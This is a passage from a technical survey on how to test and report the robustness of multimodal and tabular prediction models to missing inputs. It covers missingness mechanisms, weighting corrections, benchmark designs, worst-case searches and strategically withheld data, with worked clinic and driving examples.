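A multimodal model makes one prediction from several kinds of input, called modalities. A self-driving car may combine video with lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A hospital model may combine X-ray images, doctors' notes and laboratory results. Usually each modality has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns the input into a list of numbers, and another part combines the lists. If a whole modality is absent, such as when a patient never had an X-ray, the developer may replace its list with zeros or a fixed marker, or skip its encoder.

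MCAR, MAR and MNAR mean the same here as they do for tables, with one entry in the mask for each modality. As with tables, each combination of available modalities may have its own best prediction rule (*Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness*, 2026). The main practical difference is that there are far fewer possible masks. Four modalities allow only 15 combinations with at least one present, so a developer can test a multimodal model on every combination, but still has to decide which cases lose which modality.

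### Two standard tests

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) observes that researchers usually evaluate methods for missing modalities by measuring performance at increasing missing rates. *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions from language, sound and video, standardises two versions of this test. In the fixed version, the tester removes the same one or two modalities from every case. In the random version, the tester removes a random selection from each case but always leaves at least one of the three, so the missing rate is at most two-thirds.

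*CyIN* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) used both versions to test a model that reconstructs absent modalities from the others. On 2,199 opinion videos, the model's F1 score was 86.3 with complete inputs. It averaged 72.2 over the fixed combinations and 75.7 over the random missing rates, and was 65.9 at the highest random rate.

Both the fixed and the random version are MCAR, because what is missing does not depend on the content. In the fixed version, every case has the same mask, so the mask cannot depend on anything that differs between cases. In the random version, each case's mask is drawn at random, regardless of its content.

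Removing the same type of input from every test case can still reveal a good deal about a model. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then removed the image from every test case. Across 27 combinations of model and data set, the F1 score fell by an average of 4.74 points, ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. In 26 of the 27, the model did worse without images than a model trained only on text. Some of the loss therefore came from how the model had learned to combine text and images, rather than from the missing information.

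Recent tests that remove data at random do so in different ways. *MissBench* (2026) gives each modality its own missing rate, so video, for example, can be absent more often than text. *MuteBench* (2026) uses a random seed and each case's identification number to determine what is removed, with the same missing rates in training and testing. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) choose all the gaps before training. With three modalities and a rate of 15%, 15% of cases lose one modality and another 15% lose two. On hospital data with laboratory results, X-rays and electrocardiograms, three methods designed for missing modalities did not reliably beat a simple network that ignores whatever is absent. This is a useful warning about complicated methods, but it applies to gaps that arise by chance.

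Some researchers describe causes of missing data that their experiments leave out. In *ShapKO*, Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026) list cost, triage and tests that doctors order only under certain conditions. But their method hides modalities during training independently of the inputs and the outcome, and they evaluate it on every combination of modalities. For prostate cancer, it raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.88 when one of three types of scan was missing. They acknowledge that the method optimises average performance over the combinations and may not prioritise those common in clinics.

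Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* that cameras work poorly in fog and that lidar data become sparse or noisy in heavy rain. In their benchmark, models label every pixel of a simulated street scene using a colour camera, a depth sensor, an event camera (which records changes in brightness) and lidar. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. CMNeXt, one of the five models, scored 66.3 both with all four sensors and without lidar, but 51.0 without the colour camera and 22.9 without the depth sensor.

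Liao and colleagues combine these scores in two ways. One treats all combinations of sensors as equally likely, and the other assumes each sensor fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is 10%, CMNeXt's expected score is 60.4. Each score averages over the five kinds of weather in the scenes, although the benchmark could have used them to make failures more likely in rain or fog. This averaging could hide a larger loss in the scenes where lidar is most likely to fail.

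### One lidar failure under three assumptions

In *ICYM2I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) show how the same lidar failure can belong to any of the three classes. If the sensor breaks down by chance, the gap is MCAR. If it fails in extreme weather that is visible on the video, the gap is MAR. If it fails because of the temperature, which no sensor records, they classify the gap as MNAR.

Some invented numbers show why the cause matters. Suppose that 10% of scenes have heavy rain and that the lidar is out in 5% of all scenes. Losing the lidar makes the car's detector fail in an extra 2% of dry scenes and an extra 25% of rainy ones. If the lidar fails by chance, the overall error rate rises by

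0.05 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 25) = 0.2 percentage points.

A random-deletion test at the right missing rate would give the same figure. Now suppose that the lidar fails in 1% of dry scenes and 41% of rainy ones, which is still 5% overall. The error rate then rises by

0.9 × 0.01 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 25 = 1.0 percentage point.

This is almost five times as much because the lidar now tends to fail where losing it does the most harm, which the covariance in the earlier formula captures.

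If the video shows the rain, a developer can sort the scenes by weather, measure the effect of losing lidar in each group and weight the results by the failure rates. The developer cannot do this if an unrecorded temperature causes the failures. Even then, under the definitions used here, the missing lidar data are MNAR only if temperature is also related to what the lidar would have measured, after accounting for the video. For example, extreme cold might leave ice on the road that the camera cannot distinguish from water but that reflects laser light differently. If temperature were unrelated to anything in the scene, the failures it caused would do no more harm than random ones.

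Bad weather can also affect the camera and lidar at once. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), it reduces contrast in camera images and makes lidar data sparse and unstable. A camera that still works may show the fog that disabled the lidar. If a storm disables the camera too, the video no longer shows why either sensor failed, and MAR becomes much harder to defend.

Choi and colleagues also warn that researchers who prepare driving data may discard scenes with failed sensors. The remaining scenes then contain too little extreme weather, and deleting their lidar data at random cannot restore it.

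### How complete cases distort the value of an input

The main purpose of *ICYM2I* is to estimate how much an input would help if everyone had it, which a hospital might want to know before ordering more X-rays. Developers usually take only the cases with every modality, train models with and without the input, and compare their scores. This comparison can mislead if complete cases differ from the rest. An encouraging result may also lead the hospital to collect the input more widely, which is itself a missingness shift.

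Inverse probability weighting is a way to make the complete cases represent everyone. Let R = 1 if a case is complete, and let C stand for the recorded variables that explain which cases are complete. Each complete case gets the weight 1/π(C), where π(C) = P(R = 1 | C). If cases of a certain kind have a one-in-five chance of being complete, each complete one counts five times, for itself and for four similar cases with gaps. For any loss ℓ,

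E[R ℓ / π(C)] = E[P(R = 1 | C) ℓ / π(C)] = E[ℓ].

The first step requires MAR, meaning that once C is known, whether a case is complete must be unrelated to its inputs and outcome. The method also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being complete, because no weight can represent cases that never appear. In practice, the analyst must also estimate π(C) well. Choi and colleagues apply the weights both when training the model and when testing it, which in their simulations came closest to the results from complete data.

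One example of the problem uses 10,000 cases, each with two coin tosses coded 0 or 1. In the AND task, the outcome is 1 only if both tosses are 1. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also called AUC). It measures how often a case with outcome 1 gets a higher prediction than a case with outcome 0, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

The first toss is always recorded. The second toss and the outcome are recorded for 80% of cases if the first toss is 1, and for 20% if it is 0. (The paper states the probabilities the other way round, but its published scores match this version.)

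Among 1,000 cases, 750 do not have the outcome. The first toss equals 1 for 250 of these, or one-third, and they tie with the cases that have the outcome, so the AUROC of the first toss alone is 1 − ½ × ⅓ = 0.83. Only 300 of the 750 are complete, and the first toss equals 1 for 200 of those, or two-thirds, so the AUROC among complete cases is 1 − ½ × ⅔ = 0.67. Weighting the 200 by 1.25 and the other 100 by 5 gives 250 and 500, which restores the share of one-third.

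The published scores agree closely with this calculation. The table also includes the OR task, where the outcome is 1 if either toss is 1, and the XOR task, where it is 1 if the tosses differ.

| Task and input | AUROC on all data | Complete cases only | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, first toss | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| AND, second toss | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OR, first toss | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
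| OR, second toss | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| XOR, first toss | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| XOR, second toss | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In every task the two tosses are equally valuable, but the complete cases make one look better than the other. The result is most misleading in the XOR task, where neither toss is any use alone but the second scores 0.80 among complete cases. The first toss is usually 1 in those cases, so the outcome is usually the opposite of the second toss.

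When Choi and colleagues removed values completely at random, the complete cases gave the right scores without weighting. When the second toss's own value affected whether it was recorded, weighting did not help. In the AND task, the first toss then scored 0.93 among complete cases, with or without weighting, instead of the correct 0.83. The researchers had to estimate the weights from the first toss, which contains no information about the second, so all the complete cases got about the same weight.

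### Jokes, memes and heart disease

Choi and colleagues then tried the method on real data with artificial gaps. In 10,166 clips from TED talks, the task was to predict whether the audience would laugh. They removed the sound and video from 30% to 70% of clips, with a probability that depended on the transcript. Weighting consistently brought their estimates of how much information each input contained closer to those from the complete data. When removal depended on the sound and video themselves, weighting made almost no difference. In 9,000 memes, they removed text depending on the image. This distorted the estimates only slightly, and weighting clearly helped only when 70% of the text was missing.

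Their last study uses data with naturally occurring gaps. It covers 98,397 adults who had an electrocardiogram (ECG) and an ultrasound scan of the heart within a year of each other. About a fifth had structural heart disease, which the scan can diagnose. Only 12,587 also had a chest X-ray, so after weighting, each of these patients represents almost eight on average. The weighted AUROC was 0.82 for the ECG alone, 0.73 for the X-ray alone and 0.83 for both.

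Choi and colleagues also split the information about the disease into a part found only in the ECG, a part found only in the X-ray, a part found in both and a part that appears only when they are combined. The share found only in the X-ray fell from about 5% to 1.8% after weighting, and they conclude that X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis.

The percentages make the evidence for this conclusion look stronger than it is. The information found only in the X-ray rounds to 0.01 bits both before and after weighting, and its share fell because the estimated total rose from 0.22 to 0.57 bits. When a fifth of patients have a disease, the uncertainty about who has it is about 0.73 bits. Information of 0.57 bits would remove more than three-quarters of that uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.83. The small gain in AUROC is better evidence that the X-ray adds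 little.

Both results also depend on MAR. The researchers estimated the weights from the ECG, age and sex, but a doctor may order an X-ray because a patient is breathless, and those variables may not fully reflect breathlessness. Nobody knows the correct answer here, unlike in the experiments with artificial gaps.

### When a gap changes its meaning

In *MultiModN*, Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of combining modalities when a missing modality indicates one outcome in training and the opposite outcome in use. Their baseline, P-Fusion, fills an absent modality with neutral values and processes all the modalities together. Their own model, MultiModN, processes them one after another, updating a running summary of the patient, and skips any that are absent.

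The data came from 921 intensive-care patients who had all four modalities: chest X-rays, charted measurements, demographic information and notes on heart scans. The task was to detect an enlarged heart. For training, Swamy and colleagues removed one modality from patients in one class only, at rates of 0%, 10%, 50% and 80%. They then tested the models on complete data and on data with the pattern reversed, where only patients in the other class were missing the modality.

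At 80% missingness with the pattern reversed, P-Fusion's AUROC was 0.385, worse than guessing. MultiModN lost only about 10% and matched its performance on patients with no gaps. Swamy and colleagues call the gaps MNAR. Because the gaps depend only on the outcome, they are MAR in the training data and MNAR for a new patient, as in the earlier brain-injury example.

The reversal is highly artificial. Suppose that in training, 80% of patients with an enlarged heart lack the X-ray and all patients without an enlarged heart have it. A predictor that used only whether the X-ray was missing would have an AUROC of 0.9, which would fall to 0.1 after the reversal. If a broken scanner caused gaps equally often in both classes, the AUROC would be 0.5. Swamy and colleagues worry about hospitals that lack a test because of limited resources. That case is closer to the broken scanner, but they did not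 test it. The clinic's change from (c) to (d) is a milder reversal because, under both mechanisms, some patients with no result develop the disease and others do not.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely dangerously on the absence of a modality. It is weaker evidence that skipping an encoder makes a model resistant to MNAR in general, because the presence of a modality is also informative. If one of two equally large classes loses 80% of its X-rays and the other loses none, only one in six of the remaining X-rays comes from the first class. The X-ray encoder therefore trains on a distorted sample, even though the model skips it when there is no X-ray.

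### Newer tests that link absence to content

A few recent tests make missing data depend on conditions or content. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests driving models in simulated weather that affects cameras and lidar together. Fog blurs the images and removes lidar points with a probability that depends on their distance, which is a form of self-masking. Rain removes lidar points at random and shifts the others. This is more realistic than independent failures, but the paper tests complete lidar failure separately from the weather, so the results do not show what happens if fog causes the lidar to cut out.

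Missing modalities are rarely random in clinical data and often reflect the clinical situation and the available resources, according to *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025). *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) uses the pattern of available modalities as information about outcomes such as death and readmission. Its method consistently beat 13 others on two large databases of hospital records. This is evidence that the method suits the recording practices in those databases, but a hospital with different practices would need its own test.

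In some tasks, removing a modality can change the correct answer. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) points out that the missing part of a news item may be the false part. Suppose a post labelled "fake" combines an accurate caption with a doctored photograph. If the photograph is missing, only the accurate caption remains. A test that kept the original label would count "genuine" as an error, and a model trained on such cases could learn to reject accurate captions. The clinic example does not have this problem, because a patient has the same disease whether or not the X-ray is missing. For fake news, the tester first has to decide whether the label describes the original post or only the part the model receives.

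## How should robustness to missing inputs be tested and reported?

A useful test is based on the setting where the model will be used. Before deleting any values, the developer lists how often each input will be missing there, what causes the gaps and whether that cause is likely to change. The people who collect the data are the best source for this. A nurse at the clinic would know whether results go missing because the analyser breaks down or because ill patients stay at home. *MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) mentions two other reasons the pattern of gaps can change. Financial regulations can affect how firms report information, and the mix of people who answer a survey shifts over time.

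The developer may also find that no inputs will be missing once the model is in use. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* treats this as a separate setting, in which only the training data have gaps. A model for that setting needs to be tested on complete inputs.

### Choosing the mechanisms

The list of causes suggests which mechanisms to simulate. For a model that uses tables, a reasonable minimum at a missing rate of 30% would be:

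| Mechanism | Rule | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform MCAR | Every entry has a 30% chance of being missing | Isolated recording errors |
| Uneven MCAR | Columns have different chances that average 30% | Some instruments are less reliable |
| Block MCAR | All inputs from a device go missing together, in 30% of cases | The device is offline |
| MAR | The chance depends on inputs that are always recorded | One group of patients goes to another centre |
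| MNAR, high values missing | The chance rises with the value | Ill patients stay away |
| MNAR, low values missing | The chance falls as the value rises | Doctors skip tests when patients look well |

Deleting inputs at different rates tests a model hardest when the inputs it needs most are deleted most often. Ferrini and colleagues make each input's missing rate proportional to its mutual information with the outcome. If five inputs have mutual information of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, an overall missing rate of 30% gives them rates of 60%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 15%.

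MNAR tests need to delete low values and high values separately, since a missing value can be a bad sign or a reassuring one. Some methods of simulating missing data delete both at once. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026), for example, gives a deletion weight of 4 to values in a variable's lowest quarter and 3 to those in its highest quarter. Deleting both extremes leaves the average of the recorded values nearly unchanged, so it can hide an error that deleting only one would reveal.

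Someone who knows the clinic can correct a rule based on a stated cause, and trying several directions and strengths shows how much the score depends on them. This partly answers the objection that these rules are as arbitrary as uniform deletion. However, Näf and colleagues extend their criticism of simple benchmarks to MAR and MNAR, and the suite may still omit the mechanism that matters.

Data with naturally missing values can be used to test a model's predictions. For example, a clinic can run its model on last year's patients, leaving the gaps in place, and count the errors. This requires only the patients' outcomes, whereas scoring imputed values on such data depends on a form of the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption, as in *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*. The result applies to last year's missingness mechanism, and it doesn't show how many of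 the errors the gaps caused.

Uniform deletion still belongs in the test suite as a controlled baseline, which is how Le Morvan and Varoquaux used it. Comparing each mechanism with uniform deletion at the same rate shows how much harm comes from the pattern of the gaps rather than their number. However, the error rate under uniform deletion cannot be taken as the error rate to expect in use.

### Generating masks at a matched rate

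A logistic rule can generate both MAR and MNAR gaps:

P(Mj = 1 | x) = σ(a + b s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

For MAR, s is an input that is always recorded, or a weighted sum of several. For MNAR, s is the value of input j itself. The slope b sets the direction and strength of the dependence, and the intercept a sets the missing rate. The procedure is:

1. Choose s, b and the target missing rate.
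2. For a trial value of a, calculate σ(a + b s) for every case and take the average.
3. Raise a if the average is below the target, lower it if the average is above, and repeat until they match.
4. For each case, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and delete the value if the number is below the case's probability.
5. Record the missing rate that results, overall and for each input.

*Missing Data Imputation using Optimal Transport* (2020) finds the intercept with a search of this kind. Choosing it by hand can give an awkward rate. For example, *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) used an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 1, which removed 37.91% of values. Using the log-odds of the target rate can also miss the target. For a target of 30%, the log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, but with a slope of 2 and a standard normal s, that intercept removes about 37% of values because the logistic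 curve is not a straight line. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) adds a constant to correct this.

In the clinic, let s be 1 for an abnormal result and 0 for a normal one. The table gives the accuracy of the earlier classifier, which flags only patients with an abnormal result on file.

| Slope b | Intercept a | Abnormal results missing | Normal results missing | Accuracy |
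|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.18 | −0.58 | 6% | 36% | 87.3% |
| 0 | −0.85 | 30% | 30% | 84.4% |
| 1.97 | −1.32 | 66% | 21% | 80.1% |
| 3.93 | −1.73 | 90% | 15% | 77.2% |

The top row shows mechanism (d), the second row shows (a) and the bottom row shows (c). The missing rate is 30% throughout, so plotting accuracy against b shows an effect that the usual plot of accuracy against missing rate leaves out.

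Under MAR, the inputs that determine s must stay visible. If the tester later deletes some of them, the mechanism becomes MNAR, which is how *Missing Data Imputation using Optimal Transport* creates one of its MNAR mechanisms. The same problem arises if some of these inputs are already missing from the data. *Impute With Confidence* (2025) replaces a missing value with the column's mean before calculating s, so the unseen value cannot affect s.

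How strongly missingness depends on the data is worth reporting along with the missingness rate. *A flexible approach for variable selection in large-scale healthcare database studies* (2021) measures this strength by predicting the mask from the variables that drive missingness, and describes AUCs of 0.72 to 0.92 as strong MAR. Under (b), the risk group predicts the mask with an AUC of 0.77. In a simulation, the tester also knows the deleted values, so the same measure works for MNAR. Under (c), the test result predicts whether it is missing with an AUC of 0.79.

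In *MissMecha*, Zhou, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025) criticize most studies for simulating missing data with improvised rules that others cannot reproduce or compare. Their software offers three MCAR, eight MAR and six MNAR generators, with separate settings for each column. Testers should still publish the formula as well as the name, because the package lists as MNAR a rule that depends on observed values in the same row. Under the definitions used here, that rule would be MAR if those values stayed visible.

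### Crossing training and test mechanisms

A model can adapt to the kinds of gaps in its training data, so a test should also cover other kinds. The developer trains one version of the model under each mechanism and tests every version under all of them. The next table gives the Brier scores from this test of the clinic's mask-aware model, for patients without a result. Training under (a) and (b) leads to the same predictions.

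| Trained under | Tested under (a) | Tested under (b) | Tested under (c) | Tested under (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) or (b) | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| (c) | 0.216 | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.213 |
| (d) | 0.186 | 0.248 | 0.374 | 0.111 |

Comparisons are fair only within a column, where the patients and gaps are the same, because the difficulty of the task also changes along a row.

Subtracting the best score in a column from the others shows how much worse a model does when trained under the wrong mechanism. The difference is at most 0.052 for the model trained under (a) or (b), 0.103 for the one from (c) and 0.150 for the one from (d). A clinic that doesn't know how its missing data will change might therefore choose the model trained under random deletion. Each cell should also show the average predicted risk next to the share of patients who fall ill. Catoire and colleagues did not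 examine this kind of calibration in their simulations and left it to later work.

*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* reports a grid of this kind for 36 data sets. When the missing rate changed between training and testing, its own method, which learns the filled-in values and the classifier together, kept on average 82% of the accuracy on complete data, compared with about 70% for the best of five standard methods. It was 14 percentage points more accurate than the best standard method in each scenario when the rate rose from 30% to 50%, but 1.5 points less accurate when the rate fell from 30% to 10%. When the mechanism changed instead, the method had an advantage when tested under MNAR and a disadvantage when tested under MAR.

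A developer can add a row for a model trained to withstand change. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) trains one with weights that make doctors' test orders roughly unrelated to the outcome. Lee and colleagues delete further training values at random, so that the training data include more of the masks that might occur in use. If clinic (c) deleted another 30% of its recorded results, the predicted risk for a high-risk patient without a result would fall from 70% to 59%, which is between the correct figures for (c), 70%, and (a), 45%. The extra deletion prepares a model for new masks, but it provides no information about what a missing result will indicate about a patient after the change.

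### Reporting by mask and by group

*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* defines the recovery ratio as accuracy with missing data divided by accuracy on complete data. It rates a loss of under 2% as easy, 2% to 5% as mild, 5% to 10% as hard and anything larger as severe. The clinic's classifier always has 30% of results missing, but its loss is easy under (d), mild under (a), hard under (b) and severe under (c).

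The ratio can also make a failure look moderate. Under (c), the classifier keeps 88% of its accuracy but only 10% of its ability to find disease. Reporting results separately for each common mask makes the problem obvious, because under every mechanism the classifier finds none of the disease among patients without a result.

Differences between groups can reverse. With random deletion, the classifier finds 62% of disease cases in the high-risk group and 33% among everyone else. Under (b), it finds 22% and 40%, respectively. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), a study of fairness, tests for such effects using MAR gaps that depend only on the sensitive variable, such as sex or ethnicity. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) calls for tools to measure the uncertainty of fairness conclusions that depend on the missingness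 process.

### One complete test set for many mechanisms

The number of tests grows quickly. *MVIAnalyzer* (2025) combined four patterns of gaps, three mechanisms and five missing rates, for a total of 60 cases. Pairing each of 60 training conditions with each of 60 test conditions would give 3,600 combinations.

A complete test set can reduce the work. The developer scores every case once under every mask and stores the losses. For n cases, the estimated loss under any stated mechanism π is then

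L(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_m π_m(x_i, y_i) ℓ_m(x_i, y_i),

where ℓ_m is the loss under mask m and π_m is the probability of that mask for the case in question. Trying another mechanism changes only the weights. In the clinic, losing an abnormal result raises the classifier's error rate from 20% to 80%, and losing a normal one leaves it at 10%. If a share q of abnormal results is missing, the error rate is therefore

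0.20 × [(1 − q) × 20% + q × 80%] + 0.80 × 10% = 12% + 12% × q.

The weights for each case add up to 1, so no single case can dominate the estimate. With ten inputs, each case needs 1,024 predictions, which is usually feasible. With thirty inputs, the developer has to score a sample of masks and give more weight to those that are more common under the stated mechanism than under the sampling method. The estimate becomes unstable if a few masks receive very large weights.

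*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) reweights ordinary records, in which each patient has only one mask. In its simulation, doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If a new policy raised the log-odds of an order by 1 for everyone, these shares would become 88% and 50%. A healthy patient with a test would then count 0.50/0.27 = 1.86 times, and one without a test 0.50/0.73 = 0.68 times. These weights can be calculated because the records include whether each patient was sick. Under (c), the clinic would have to count each abnormal result on file seven times to represent (a), but it cannot learn that number from its files.

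A more basic objection is that complete cases may be an unusual sample, as they are in clinic (c). Even if it stated the mechanism correctly, the clinic would estimate an accuracy of 88.2% from its complete records, when the true accuracy is 77.2%. Inverse probability weighting can correct the sample if the gaps are MAR. Otherwise the clinic has to recall a random sample of patients, and ill patients may stay away again.

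### Finding the worst mechanism within limits

There are endless MNAR mechanisms, so no test suite can include them all. The developer can instead set limits on the mechanism and look for the worst one within them. Suppose the clinic knows that 30% of results are missing and that every patient's chance of a missing result is between 15% and 90%. The developer can find the worst case by starting every patient at 15%, then raising the chance to 90% for the patients whose predictions would worsen most without the result, until the average reaches 30%. One patient in five will then be at 90%.

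The answer depends on what the mechanism can respond to:

| The chance may depend on | Worst mechanism | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk group | 75% missing in the high-risk group, 15% among the rest | 81.7% |
| Risk group and test result | 90% of abnormal results missing, 15% of normal ones | 77.2% |
| Risk group, test result and disease | 90% of abnormal results missing if the patient develops the disease and 15% if not, 19% of normal ones | 74.2% |

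The top two rows use mechanisms (b) and (c), so each mechanism is the worst of its kind within these limits. In the bottom row, the classifier is less accurate than flagging nobody, which would be right for 76% of patients.

With many inputs, the search is harder. Thams and colleagues limit how far the log-odds may shift and approximate the loss after a shift of δ by

E[ℓ] + δ G + ½ δ² H.

In the laboratory example, if the shift is the same for everyone, G is the average covariance between the loss and whether the doctor orders the test, among patients of the same age and disease status. It plays much the same role as the covariance in the earlier formula for random deletion. H measures how the effect changes as the shift grows.

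They tested the method on an image classifier by varying the frequency of attributes such as baldness through 31 adjustable parameters. Within the chosen limit, it found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A search that maximised the reweighted loss estimated accuracy at 82.1% under the shifts it found, but the true accuracy was 88.9%, so those shifts were milder. The search had apparently picked shifts for which the estimate was badly wrong. A developer who searches for a worst-case missingness mechanism should therefore measure performance under it again on fresh cases.

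Limits on the worst case are needed but hard to choose. Without any limit, the worst policy in the laboratory example tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. Thams and colleagues warn that limits that are too narrow, or that omit an important kind of change, give falsely reassuring results. *RIFLE* (Baharlouei, Ogudu and colleagues, 2021) applies worst-case reasoning to training. It fits a model to the worst distribution whose averages and covariances lie within intervals estimated from the recorded data. In clinic (c), an interval around the recorded 2.9% of abnormal results would, with enough data, exclude the true 20%.

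### Inputs withheld on purpose

Limits are hardest to justify when people choose what to reveal and know how the model will respond. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of applicants to American colleges, who can take either of two admission tests. Some take both and report only the better score, and the college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took one. Which scores are missing depends on the classifier, so changing the classifier also changes the missingness mechanism.

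To test for strategic withholding, the developer finds the most favourable decision each person could obtain by hiding inputs and counts how often that decision is wrong. This can be calculated from the stored scores for every mask. Krishnaswamy and colleagues ran the test on four credit-approval data sets, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They used four inputs and removed 20% of the values at random to represent innocent gaps. Each table cell gives accuracy with honest reporting, then with strategic withholding.

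| Classifier | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for different sets of inputs | 80.8%, 54.5% | 63.1%, 50.8% | 67.0%, 51.1% | 66.5%, 59.0% |
| Imputation with the mean or most common value | 79.6%, 79.1% | 66.3%, 58.0% | 71.4%, 66.0% | 67.0%, 61.8% |
| Hill-climbing | 79.2%, 79.2% | 63.9%, 63.9% | 65.9%, 65.9% | 64.8%, 64.8% |

Separate models did badly because applicants could choose which model judged them. Imputation stayed more accurate in the Australian data than in the other three data sets because the filled-in values counted against applicants, so hiding an input seldom helped. When the classifier used all the inputs, its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 70.1% in the Australian data and to between 50% and 52% in the others.

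Hill-climbing is one of three methods that Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed to be "truthful", meaning that hiding an input can never improve the decision. Another is a logistic regression with no negative coefficients, applied to inputs that are never negative, so that replacing a value with zero cannot raise the score. But with honest reporting in the Polish data, hill-climbing was 5.5 percentage points less accurate than imputation. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that truthful methods may also hurt people who lack information for innocent reasons. The figures for strategic hiding describe an extreme case, because they assume that everyone knows the classifier and responds perfectly. The test is most relevant for inputs that the person being judged controls and has a reason to hide.

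### Wording the claim

"Robust to missing data" names neither a mechanism nor a size of loss, so no test can establish it. "Robust to 30% missing data" adds a rate but still covers both (c) and (d). The clinic could make more precise claims about its classifier:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Uniform random deletion of 30% of test results lowers accuracy from 88.0% to 84.4%." | A random-deletion test on complete cases that represent the clinic's patients |
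| "With 30% of results missing, accuracy is between 77% and 87% under the four published mechanisms." | The same test cases, the rule for each mechanism, the missing rates that resulted and a score for each mechanism |
| "With 30% of results missing, accuracy is at least 77% if each patient's chance of a missing result depends only on risk group and result and stays between 15% and 90%." | A worst-case search, a check on fresh cases and outside evidence for the limits |
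| "At this clinic last year, the classifier was right for 77% of patients and found 7% of those who developed the disease." | Outcomes for all patients, with or without a result, reported by mask and by risk group |

The last claim, which assumes that the clinic's mechanism is (c), is the most useful to a doctor there and the least transferable to another hospital. To extend the claim to next year, the clinic would also need reason to believe that results will keep going missing for the same reasons. It could add a condition to the claim, such as "until the clinic changes how it orders or collects tests", and track both the missing rate and the share of patients without a result who develop the disease. If either changed markedly, the clinic would need to test robustness again, though only the share who develop the disease would reveal a change from (c) to (a).
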